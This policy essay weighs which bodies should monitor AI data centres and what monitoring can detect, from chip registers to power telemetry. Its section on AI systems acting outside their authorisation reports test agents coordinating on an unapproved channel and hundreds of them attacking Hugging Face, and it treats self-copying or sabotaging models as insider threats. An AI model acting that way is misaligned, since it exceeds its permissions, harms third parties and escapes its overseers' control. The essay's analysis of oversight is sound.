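# Military and security agencies as monitors of AI data centres

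## What there is to monitor in AI data centres, and who could do it

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of specialised chips on which companies train and run AI systems. Governments increasingly treat these sites as a matter of national security, and some officials and researchers want a public body to watch and inspect them and enforce rules on the companies inside. Security bodies (armed forces, intelligence agencies and national security police services) are among the candidates. Whether any of them should have these powers depends first on what there is to see at a site and who controls it, and then on what people mean by "monitoring", which covers several different jobs.

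### Chips, weights and the firms at one site

A data centre looks like a plain warehouse from the outside and contains long halls of server racks, with cooling equipment and backup generators. More than ten thousand operate worldwide, according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. AI sites stand out by their power density, as a rack of AI chips can draw over a hundred kilowatts, compared with five to fifteen for a rack of ordinary processors. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A mandate that lists sites by name or sets a size threshold in megawatts will therefore go out of date quickly.

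An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. A cluster is a set of these chips with connections fast enough for them to work on one task, and compute is the processing capacity they supply. A developer uses a cluster for a training run, the computation that produces an AI model. Running the finished model for users, called inference, is a separate activity that can happen in the same building or on another continent. The training run produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model without having paid for the chips that made it. Chips are bulky and an inspector can count them, but a thief can carry weights out on a drive or send them over a network.

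Several firms are involved in OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such sites through satellite images, permits and company statements, estimates in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* that the campus reached 824 megawatts in November 2026, with computing power equal to about 1.02 million Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison. Crusoe, an infrastructure company, and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the site, according to a press report that the technology commentator M.G. Siegler quotes. RCR Wireless' *Crusoe secures $11.6bn for OpenAI's Stargate DC in Texas* names a third partner in their joint venture, Primary Digital Infrastructure. Oracle, the cloud provider, owns the chips and leases the computing power to OpenAI, the AI developer. OpenAI's customers use the finished models and don't need to know which data centre runs them. Epoch AI's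 *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* describes a similar arrangement at a site twenty kilometres away, where Vantage is the site's developer, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

A law that puts duties on "the owner" of a data centre may apply to the wrong company. The owner of the building controls the doors and can read the electricity meter, but the cloud provider has the records of who used which machines and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers could probably use such records to tell a large training run from inference and to work out how much compute it used. They could not tell what data went into the training unless the developer gave them access to its code and data. Some companies, including Meta, supply their own compute, so no separate provider keeps an independent record.

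Outsiders can find it hard to establish even who owns, operates or uses a data centre. Epoch AI's database lists 96 sites, and gives a chip owner for 86 and a user for 71. Epoch AI warns that the chip owner is not necessarily the owner or operator of the facility.

### Four jobs that share a name

The first job is guarding the site against break-ins and damage. A guard who checks fingerprints at the gate does this, as does an air-defence crew that shoots down a drone. Private firms already sell routine protection. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* describes a trade in fences, cameras, biometric checkpoints and robot guard dogs.

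Data centres face a real threat of air attack, against which robot dogs are little use. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. The strikes in the Emirates were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict, Fortune reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that the Bahrain site was also a deliberate target, attacked to identify the role such centres play in enemy military and intelligence work. This is hard to reconcile with the account of falling debris, and Amazon declined to comment on the claim.

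The US government still does little of this work. The advocacy group ARI notes in *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) that the AI sector is not formally recognised as critical infrastructure, and so lacks the coordination, asset mapping and protection standards that its importance would warrant. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for a federal framework to update data centre security and reduce barriers to building more data centres. Neither task requires a guard to know what the chips are computing.

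Looking for spies and thieves is different work from monitoring data centres. On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer who, the Department of Justice alleges in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. The charge is unproven. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, called the protection of technology like OpenAI's "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities". OpenAI had no indication that the man took model weights, source code or customer data, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, and the company's own staff found the device and called the FBI. The room was in a San Francisco office. A power to enter data centres would have added nothing to the case, because this kind of work involves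 investigating people wherever they are.

The third job is checking what the chips are used for. An inspector goes through a data centre's log of chip-hours to see whether enough hours are unaccounted for to hide a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this method compute accounting, and say that most of the verification techniques they survey need years of research before anyone could rely on them. They also think that physical access can often make up for missing technology, which is one reason people keep proposing inspectors.

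Enforcing rules comes last: a regulator does it by ordering a cloud provider to cut off a developer that has no licence.

The second and third jobs can conflict, because counter-intelligence officers want as few people as possible near the weights and code, and an inspector who checks use adds one more. Guarding and enforcing can also conflict, because a force that protects a site needs the operator's trust, which is harder to keep if the force may also shut the site down. One agency could still do all of these jobs, but whoever drafts its mandate should know that they are separate before combining them.

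The United States may be about to combine all four. On 4 October 2026 President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with 120 days to submit recommendations. Its committees cover incident reporting and response, the protection of critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*. Clayton described the aim as letting Americans know that "the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*.

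### The bodies that might do them

A civilian agency is a public regulator or standards body outside the military and intelligence services. The US Department of Commerce had this role under Executive Order 14110 of 2023. According to Heim and colleagues, who wrote while the order was in force, the department was drafting a rule that would make cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. Companies do much of the work in such a scheme, as banks do when they check their clients for money laundering. Heim and colleagues propose that providers secure the sites, keep the records, verify what customers do and, in some cases, cut them off. If that works, the state may need rather few staff on site.

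Police investigate crimes and usually enter a site because they suspect one. Intelligence agencies, such as the US National Security Agency, collect information on threats, often in secret and often abroad. The FBI does both police work and counterintelligence, so it counts as a security body.

The armed forces have a commercial interest in some data centres, as well as being the obvious body to defend them against missiles. The US Army has offered land at nine bases to commercial developers (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). An Army spokesperson told Truthout, for *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*, that private developers would finance, build and operate two earlier projects, at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, on fifty-year leases. The Army would take computing capacity instead of cash rent. An army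 that monitored such a site would be inspecting its own tenant and supplier, and would lose computing capacity if it shut the site down.

An international inspectorate would answer to several states. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear plants and interview staff. For AI, such a body is still only a proposal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would limit inspections to the largest clusters and might have inspectors check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering, to protect trade secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows another IAEA practice, checking a building's design for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. States may refuse inspections, in which case intelligence agencies tend to take over the monitoring. The Soviet Union, for example, long objected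 to inspectors on its soil, and the arms control agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence-gathering instead.

### Watching and compelling

A monitoring power is legal authority to observe a site, enter it or demand information about it, while an enforcement power is legal authority to penalise, stop, seize or disable. An inspector with only monitoring powers who discovers ten thousand undeclared chips can only report them. Scher and Thiergart describe verification as giving one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations, and they leave enforcement out of their scope.

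Monitoring powers vary in strength. The weakest requires a cloud provider to keep records and hand them over only when it finds a violation or receives a lawful demand. A stronger power requires the provider to report every large training run without being asked. The power to enter the data centre is stronger still.

At the top of the scale, a power granted for monitoring can also be a power to restrict. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes treaty text under which a technical body could limit the speed of the connections between chips, or the rate at which the chips calculate, to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training. The stated aim is verification, but a cluster with slow enough connections cannot train a large model efficiently, whether or not anyone is inspecting it.

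Officials can also compel companies informally. Between May and August 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. "We immediately told Anthropic, you need to get in there and assist", Clayton said, according to MeriTalk. The accord between the White House and the AI companies is voluntary, and mandatory incident reporting is still under consideration. Such an instruction may work well without a statute behind it, but it gives the company nothing to appeal against.

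### Testing the stated purpose

A pretext is a stated purpose that is not the main reason someone seeks or uses a power. It differs from mission creep, in which officials use a power for purposes beyond the one they received it for, perhaps after years of honest use. Safety and security are attractive pretexts because the dangers are often real and officials can say the evidence is secret. Four questions help to test such a claim without assuming the answer.

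1. Do the powers fit the stated purpose? A force that is there to stop drones needs the perimeter and the airspace. If the bill also lets it read training records, somebody should explain why.
2. Could a less intrusive body do the job? If a civilian inspector could count the chips just as well, the case for sending soldiers has to rest on something else.
3. Do internal records give another reason? Budget requests, emails and minutes may show what officials wanted before they settled on what to say.
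4. Does the power end when the purpose does? An emergency power with no expiry date deserves suspicion, however real the emergency.

Anyone with the draft law can ask the first, second and fourth questions before the vote. The third usually has to wait for a court case, an audit or a leak, although it can produce the most direct evidence. One bad answer proves little, since legislators often copy broad clauses from old statutes, but three or four are much harder to explain innocently.

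*The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) reports that plaintiffs in a Mississippi lawsuit argue that data centres are operating illegally and polluting their surroundings, and that the Justice Department replied that the country needs the sites for national security. *Trump's Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes a filing supporting the AI company xAI's right to avoid permitting processes. In the filing, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer called the continued operation of Grok, xAI's model, a matter of "paramount national security" and said the department had used Grok in striking 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

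Even if the department's security claim is sincere and entirely true, it shows only that the department wants Grok to keep running, not that Grok can run only without permits. The case for running without permits would be strong if applying for one meant switching the machines off in wartime, but weak if xAI could apply while they ran. The Pentagon has also paid xAI at least $200 million, an interest that is relevant to the third question but doesn't settle it.

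Protected areas, where the law restricts the use of land or sea to conserve nature, are a useful comparison. There too, a protective purpose has justified boundaries, patrols and an armed presence, often in places the state had other reasons to want to control. Their record is much longer than that of data centres, and it shows what happened to these powers after the first emergency had passed.

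## Deciding what a security body would be needed for

People who want a security body to have powers over AI data centres usually have one or more of five purposes: stopping foreign states from stealing model weights, defending sites against sabotage and attack, finding undeclared clusters, enforcing export controls on chips, and responding when AI systems act outside their authorisation. These purposes need different powers, and a law whose only stated purpose is "national security" could justify all of those powers at once. Lawmakers should therefore ask, for each purpose, whether a civilian agency or the site's operator could do the work instead.

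### Stopping foreign states stealing model weights

Stealing a model is much cheaper than building one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the non-profit research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who has the weights needs only enough chips to run the model, and can then use it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

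Foreign intelligence services are far better at theft than criminal gangs. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and defined five security levels by how capable an attacker a system should be able to keep out.

| Level | Attackers the system should keep out | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
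| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Guards at the data centre, weights only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access to the weights, a programme against insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of security |

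RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would "likely require assistance from the national security community". SL5 means protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most secret intelligence. The study does not recommend a mandate for a security body, since it covers only what AI companies can do for themselves. Some of the study's experts thought that SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the study's lead author, has since proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

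*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft attempt to work out what SL5 would involve, written by a task force that includes security engineers from AI companies, data centre firms and government specialists. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft leaves most of the work to the companies, which would build the isolated networks and secure rooms. A company's own chief security officer could approve the facility.

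Thiergart and colleagues think adequate staff vetting is the main thing companies may be unable to supply. They propose five tiers of private clearance, which they call the strongest feasible substitute for the government's system. To go further, a company might need classified contracts, an arrangement for sharing information with the government, or a new law. Vetting is a gap because no federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centres, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026). But a vetting officer works from records and interviews, and does not need to enter a server hall.

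Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, consulted 21 experts for *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* and found that AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. Part of the reason is that companies are likely to spend too little on security, since some of the harm from a breach falls on their competitors and the country. Companies may also keep breaches to themselves. OpenAI judged that the attacker behind a significant breach in 2023 was acting alone, and did not notify the authorities.

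This is a good argument for government involvement, but a weaker one for involving a security body. Grunewald and Gershovich point out that foreign spies frequently breach high-security government systems too. They make four recommendations, none of which puts a security body inside a data centre: a security standard for AI data centres, funding for research, sharing of information about incidents, and a move away from Chinese components. The Pentagon and the National Security Agency would advise on the standard, but a civilian agency would write it.

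Harris and Harris (2025), who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, want much more in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They write that America's leading AI companies are all "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). Much of their evidence comes from unnamed interviewees, so readers cannot check it. They also cite public cases, including a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets and Chinese state-backed hackers who obtained a Microsoft key that opened customers' encrypted data. These cases show that the threat is real, but extra guards at a data centre would probably have stopped neither. Some secrets are even harder to guard at a site, because a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give away a valuable research idea, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes.

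Harris and Harris argue more convincingly that the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government does, because Chinese spies can target American AI companies while American intelligence agencies face constitutional limits on spying on them. The US government could close much of this gap by requiring companies to report on their work to a civilian agency, and secret collection would help only if the companies lied.

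There is already a draft civilian standard, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, published for public comment in July 2026. It covers theft of models, poisoned training data, tampered hardware and abuse of access by insiders. Its remedies include strict limits on what each user can reach, hardware that protects data during computation, and human approval before a model goes into service, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein.

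However, the draft is a poor match for SL5's requirements. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the perimeter, building, power, cooling and staff to a separate initiative, so it doesn't yet address vetting. It is also voluntary, although Wiley Rein expects that government contracts may come to require it, as they have earlier NIST standards.

A civilian agency could have much stronger powers than NIST. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and set out four options for AI. The strictest would create a new institute in the Department of Commerce. Its inspectors could visit in person, government testers could try to break into a company's systems, and the institute could suspend operations. Mitch and colleagues consider this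 their best option against state attackers and the most expensive for companies. If they are right, security agencies would still need to supply warnings, testers and help with vetting, but civilians could keep the powers of entry and enforcement.

### Defending sites against sabotage and attack

No company can be expected to defend itself against a foreign air force. The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 are the best evidence that at least some sites need military protection.

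Iran hit the two sites in the United Arab Emirates with Shahed 136 drones, causing fires and power cuts, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Fire suppression systems then caused water damage, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Cloud providers divide a region into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the strikes impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the outages affected banking and payments. Further attacks damaged Amazon's facilities in Bahrain later in March and in April, and Amazon expected full restoration to take months, according to the digital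 rights group SMEX.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said that the data centres supported American military and intelligence networks. No outsider has established whether the sites they hit did so. Cobb County Courier's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers* quotes researchers at Just Security, who noted that the United States requires cloud companies to keep government and military data in the country or on its own bases. Moving that data to Amazon's Gulf sites would have needed special authorisation, and the researchers knew of none. However, RUSI points out that Amazon is one of four companies in a $9 billion contract to supply cloud services to the US armed forces.

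RUSI also gives reasons for the strikes that have little to do with what was on the servers. The strikes hurt America's Gulf allies, imposed economic costs and used up air defence missiles. The military justification may therefore have been sincere, a pretext or partly both. It was also easy to extend to other companies. On 11 March the Tasnim news agency listed dozens of further sites as suitable targets, including Microsoft and Google data centres, according to The Intercept (2026). Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that Iran later threatened, but did not strike, a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates that is part of Stargate, OpenAI's building programme.

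The case for military protection is strong in such places, but its effect is limited. Brookings lists reinforced buildings, underground construction, drone jamming and air defence as possible measures, but warns that they are expensive and may not stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones. An attacker can also cut off the power supply. It is unclear who is responsible for protecting a site. According to the American Security Project, no legal framework defines what the US government must do for privately owned, American-linked AI sites abroad. An operator can reduce the damage by keeping spare capacity hundreds of miles away, beyond the reach of the same attack.

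Military involvement can also make a site more of a target. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that an attacker must treat a data centre as civilian unless there is enough information to conclude that it makes an effective contribution to military action. Even then, the attacker must weigh the harm to civilians who depend on it. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) argues that strikes like Iran's risk being indiscriminate and unlawful.

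Under this rule, running military software in a data centre weakens its legal protection more than posting soldiers at the gate does, although an air-defence battery is a military target in its own right. An army that guards a site in exchange for some of its compute could therefore weaken that protection by using the compute. I would not rely too much on civilian status, since Iran hit sites whose military use nobody had shown, but giving it up still gives an attacker a better excuse.

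The American Security Project expects physical attacks on American data centres to come more often from people in the country than from foreign states. It reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have thrown homemade explosives at generators and other outdoor equipment. Police can investigate these attacks under ordinary criminal law. Nobody knows how common they are, because operators have no general duty to report intrusions.

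Foreign states are more likely to prepare sabotage through computer networks. The American Security Project describes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that got into American energy, water and communications systems to disrupt them if war broke out over Taiwan. The group spent ten months inside a small Massachusetts utility that supplies electricity and water. AI data centres depend on such utilities, so an attacker may be able to disrupt one without touching the site. The FBI identified about 200 organisations that the hackers had compromised. This is useful work for a security body, which can pass on what it finds without taking control of the victims' systems.

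The American Security Project also claims that no federal agency is responsible for analysing new risks to data centres, coordinating with the industry and leading the response to an attack. The same report explains that data centres fall under several of the 16 official sectors of critical infrastructure, which have different lead agencies, so several agencies have some responsibility for them but no single one is in charge. It proposes making AI data centres a seventeenth sector under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a civilian body, which would set minimum standards and receive reports of attacks.

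A saboteur can also tamper with a model during training without damaging the building, for example by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that NIST write voluntary standards to guard against such tampering, with the top level designed to resist the most capable states. Air defence cannot stop this kind of sabotage, and most of the engineers who could detect it work for the developer.

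### Finding undeclared clusters

A government may fear that a company or another state is training AI on an undeclared cluster. Intelligence agencies have satellites, informants and intercepted messages, which a civilian regulator lacks. The best precedent is early arms control with the Soviet Union.

This argument is much weaker for sites inside the United States. Help Net Security notes that the largest AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts at fixed, known addresses, and Brookings calls data centres costly to conceal. Epoch AI, a private organisation, already tracks dozens of them. A civilian agency could do better by requiring electricity suppliers, builders and chip sellers to report large projects. It could then investigate any site whose electricity use or chip purchases didn't match its declarations.

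The difficult cases are smaller clusters, whose detection depends on technical methods still being developed, and clusters in countries that refuse inspectors. An intelligence agency looking for a cluster abroad needs authority to operate abroad. It can tell a civilian agency what it finds, and it gains little from a power to enter declared data centres in the United States. The one exception is if a foreign state were secretly using a cluster in the United States. The FBI would then have a counterintelligence case, but it could investigate under its existing authority, with a warrant for the particular site.

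### Enforcing export controls on chips

Export controls restrict which chips a company may sell abroad, and to whom. Buyers can get around them with front companies, false paperwork and smuggling, so supporters of a security role argue that enforcement needs intelligence on who is behind a purchase. According to Brookings, Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips are portable enough to smuggle, while the much larger Cerebras WSE-3 is far harder to steal.

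The United States already gives most of this work to a civilian agency. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, licenses exports and has its own criminal investigators, while customs officers inspect shipments. Intelligence agencies can tell both which companies and routes to look at without having powers over data centres.

Checking becomes harder after a chip has reached its buyer. American officials cannot enter a data centre in another country without permission, and the local government may have its own legal powers over the site. Brookings raises this problem for the large AI data centres that the United States agreed in 2025 to support in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It is best dealt with before the sale, when the Department of Commerce can make inspections a condition of the licence. Grunewald and Gershovich suggest that governments could also use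 a data centre security standard to set requirements for exports. Buyers who refused such conditions would not get the chips, so they would have a strong incentive to accept them without any military involvement.

A foreign customer can also rent chips in an American data centre without importing any. Guards and customs officers would see nothing unusual. The obvious evidence is the cloud provider's customer records, and a civilian agency can demand those too.

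### Responding when AI systems act outside their authorisation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

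The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, and it then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). This delay is the best argument for bringing in a security body early. A company under attack often cannot tell whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or somebody else's AI. Until it knows, it can reasonably treat the attack as a possible crime or act of espionage, both of which the FBI can investigate.

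The crucial evidence about the agents' behaviour was the record of what they did and wrote, much of which OpenAI held. An inspector walking through the data centre would have learned very little, because the racks look the same whatever the agents are doing. On 26 August OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published reports on the incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR and Redwood are private bodies with no power to compel anyone.

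The investigation didn't need a security body to establish what had happened, but it did need OpenAI's cooperation. Another company might refuse, or give investigators only the records that suited it. A civilian agency with authority to demand logs and interview staff could deal with that. The National Transportation Safety Board already works this way after plane crashes. It can compel evidence, and it leaves prosecution to others.

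The operator is also usually best placed to stop its own AI agents, because it can switch off the machines. Guo and Tomlinson count these agents as possible "insiders" at a data centre, since they act autonomously and have access to its systems. Thiergart and colleagues also treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as an insider threat. They expect defences against foreign states to help, but their first draft has no measures specifically for this problem. An agency would therefore have few ready-made measures to take over.

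The case for a security body would be much stronger if the operator refused to stop its agents, or if the agents had copied themselves to machines the operator did not control. Someone would have to enforce a shutdown order if the operator refused, and finding the copies would require a search across several companies and perhaps several countries. A law could give a security body a role in these two cases without giving it routine access to every site.

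### What the five purposes require

| Purpose | What it requires | What it does not require |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping foreign states stealing model weights | Strong security by the operator, better staff vetting, warnings from intelligence agencies, and a body that can enforce a standard | A permanent security body inside the data centre |
| Defending sites against sabotage and attack | Guards and police at home, air defence where a military threat exists, secure utilities, and spare capacity elsewhere | Military access to training records or weights, or military use of the site's compute |
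| Finding undeclared clusters | Intelligence collection abroad; records of electricity use, construction and chip sales at home | Routine intelligence access to declared domestic sites |
| Enforcing chip export controls | Licences with inspection conditions, customs checks, criminal investigators, cloud customer records, and intelligence about smuggling | The armed forces, or a general power to enter domestic data centres |
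| Responding when AI systems act outside their authorisation | An operator that can shut its systems down, prompt reporting, an investigator who can demand logs, and police help when the attacker is unknown or the operator refuses to act | Routine monitoring by a security body |

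## Checking what monitoring can detect

A monitoring body has to find out whether a site contains a large cluster and what that cluster is computing. Satellites and sales records help only with the first question. Answering the second requires equipment inside the data centre, access to the developer's code, or someone who works there and is willing to talk. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues call the step from locating a data centre to knowing how it is used "a large leap". Much of the technology for that step is still experimental.

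### Satellite and infrared images

Satellite images can show a data centre under construction, along with its power lines and cooling equipment. Scher and Thiergart rate this method as highly feasible and ready within a year. However, they think images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from ordinary ones, and may not always distinguish a data centre from another industrial building. Infrared images also show heat. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a hot roof shows that a building uses a lot of power, but not what it uses the power for.

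Satellite images are most useful for choosing which sites to inspect. A civilian agency can buy commercial images. Intelligence agencies have better satellites, but even their sharper images don't show which chips are inside a building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Six include satellites, but only two include cyber or signals intelligence, which means breaking into computer systems or intercepting communications.

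### Power and supply records

Electricity records are more precise than images, and a regulator can demand them from suppliers. How much they reveal depends on the size of cluster the law covers.

Suppose a law covers any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. The inputs here are illustrative. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100, the cluster needs 100,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, it draws 140 megawatts. Chips in a training run spend some time waiting for data, so assume the cluster achieves 40% of its maximum speed, or 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. It then reaches 10²⁶ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations until the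 government rescinded the order in January 2025.

The same threshold covers a smaller site if the chips are newer. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 2 kilowatts is a reasonable allowance for each chip with its cooling.

| | H100-class chip | B200-class chip |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, each chip | 10¹⁵ | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ |
| Chips needed for 10²⁰ operations per second | 100,000 | about 44,000 |
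| Power per chip, with cooling | 1.4 kW | 2 kW |
| Power for the whole site | 140 MW | about 89 MW |
| Time to reach 10²⁶ operations at 40% of maximum speed | about 29 days | about 29 days |

Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI's site at Abilene, scaled down to the same threshold, give a similar figure of about 81 megawatts. A law that used 100 megawatts as a substitute for 10²⁰ operations a second would cover the older site but not the newer one. The gap would keep growing. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips perform about 1.6 times more operations per watt each year. At that rate, the 140 megawatts would fall to about 34 within three years.

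Training methods also improve, and Scher and Thiergart cite another estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, after two years a developer could match the original 10²⁶-operation model with about a ninth of the compute, which the same cluster would supply in a little over three days. Lawmakers who want to cover every model above a fixed level of capability will have to keep lowering the threshold, which will bring in smaller sites. It is easier to cover only the most capable models of the day, because the developers with the most compute will probably still be making them.

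Power records are much less useful for finding small sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, according to Scher and Thiergart, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They cite estimates from 2023 and 2024 that about 500 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and that more than 80% of data centre electricity went to work other than AI. A search of electricity records for sites this size would therefore mostly find ordinary data centres. Builders' accounts and orders for specialised equipment could narrow the list.

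### Chip sales records

Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips than look for secret buildings. Fewer than twenty factories make the most advanced AI chips, so a regulator could record each new chip as it left the factory and follow it to its data centre. They think a register of the chips' owners and locations could be ready within a year.

The main gap is the millions of chips that companies bought before any such register existed. Stolen or missing chips are also hard to find, because from a distance they look like any other computer equipment. A register is only as reliable as the reports behind it, so somebody has to check a sample. If 5% of the chips on a site's register were missing, an inspector who looked for 100 of them at random would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one missing. If only one in a thousand were missing, the chance would fall to about 10%.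 Sampling is good at catching large diversions, which matter most for a law about large clusters.

Monitors could eventually locate a chip by having it exchange messages with servers around the world, because the response times would show roughly where it was. Scher and Thiergart expect this to take two to four years, partly because each chip needs a secret identifying key that nobody can copy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes location tracking through updates to existing chips, but only as a supplement to other methods.

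Nothing here needs a security body, although intelligence on smuggling would help to find chips that had left the register.

### Cameras, inspectors and staff

Inspectors with legal access to a site can count its chips and compare their identity numbers with the register. Cameras can then show whether anyone adds, removes or alters chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart think that countries could start counting chips within a year, and that joint monitoring of the gates would take less than two. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to continuous monitoring of this kind in the START nuclear treaty.

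A correct count shows that the declared chips are there, but not how they are being used, and it covers only the rooms that inspectors may enter. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, where outside inspection would be much harder. The US Army, by contrast, plans to host commercial data centres on its bases. This may protect them better, but it could also make independent checks more difficult.

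Staff can often tell monitors what a cluster is computing, which no camera can show. Baker and colleagues identify six main methods of verification, three of which rely on people: protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with employees, and intelligence work. These three are the closest to being ready, and they benefit from the number of people who build large models. Published credits list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, although the companies count contributors differently. Any contributor might report a violation, but a small, loyal team might not, and teams could shrink as AI systems do more of the work.

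A civilian agency can run a whistleblower programme and interview employees, who may speak more freely to an agency that cannot arrest them or take away their security clearance. Of the methods discussed here, only recruiting secret sources and intercepting messages clearly require an intelligence agency. These can work without the operator's cooperation, but their results are the hardest for anyone else to check.

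### Devices on chips, networks and power cables

Technical monitoring can use security features inside the chips, network devices that read the data passing between chips, or sensors that measure physical quantities such as electric current. Baker and colleagues think all three could eventually work, but that an operator could probably get around them until researchers solve several hard problems. The security features may require new chips. The most powerful network devices would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment that connects chips. Sensors are easier to add to an existing site, but precise measurements might need one for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

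Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the readings of power, temperature and activity that Nvidia chips already produce. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, and taught a program to recognise training. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cables to avoid relying on readings the operator controls.

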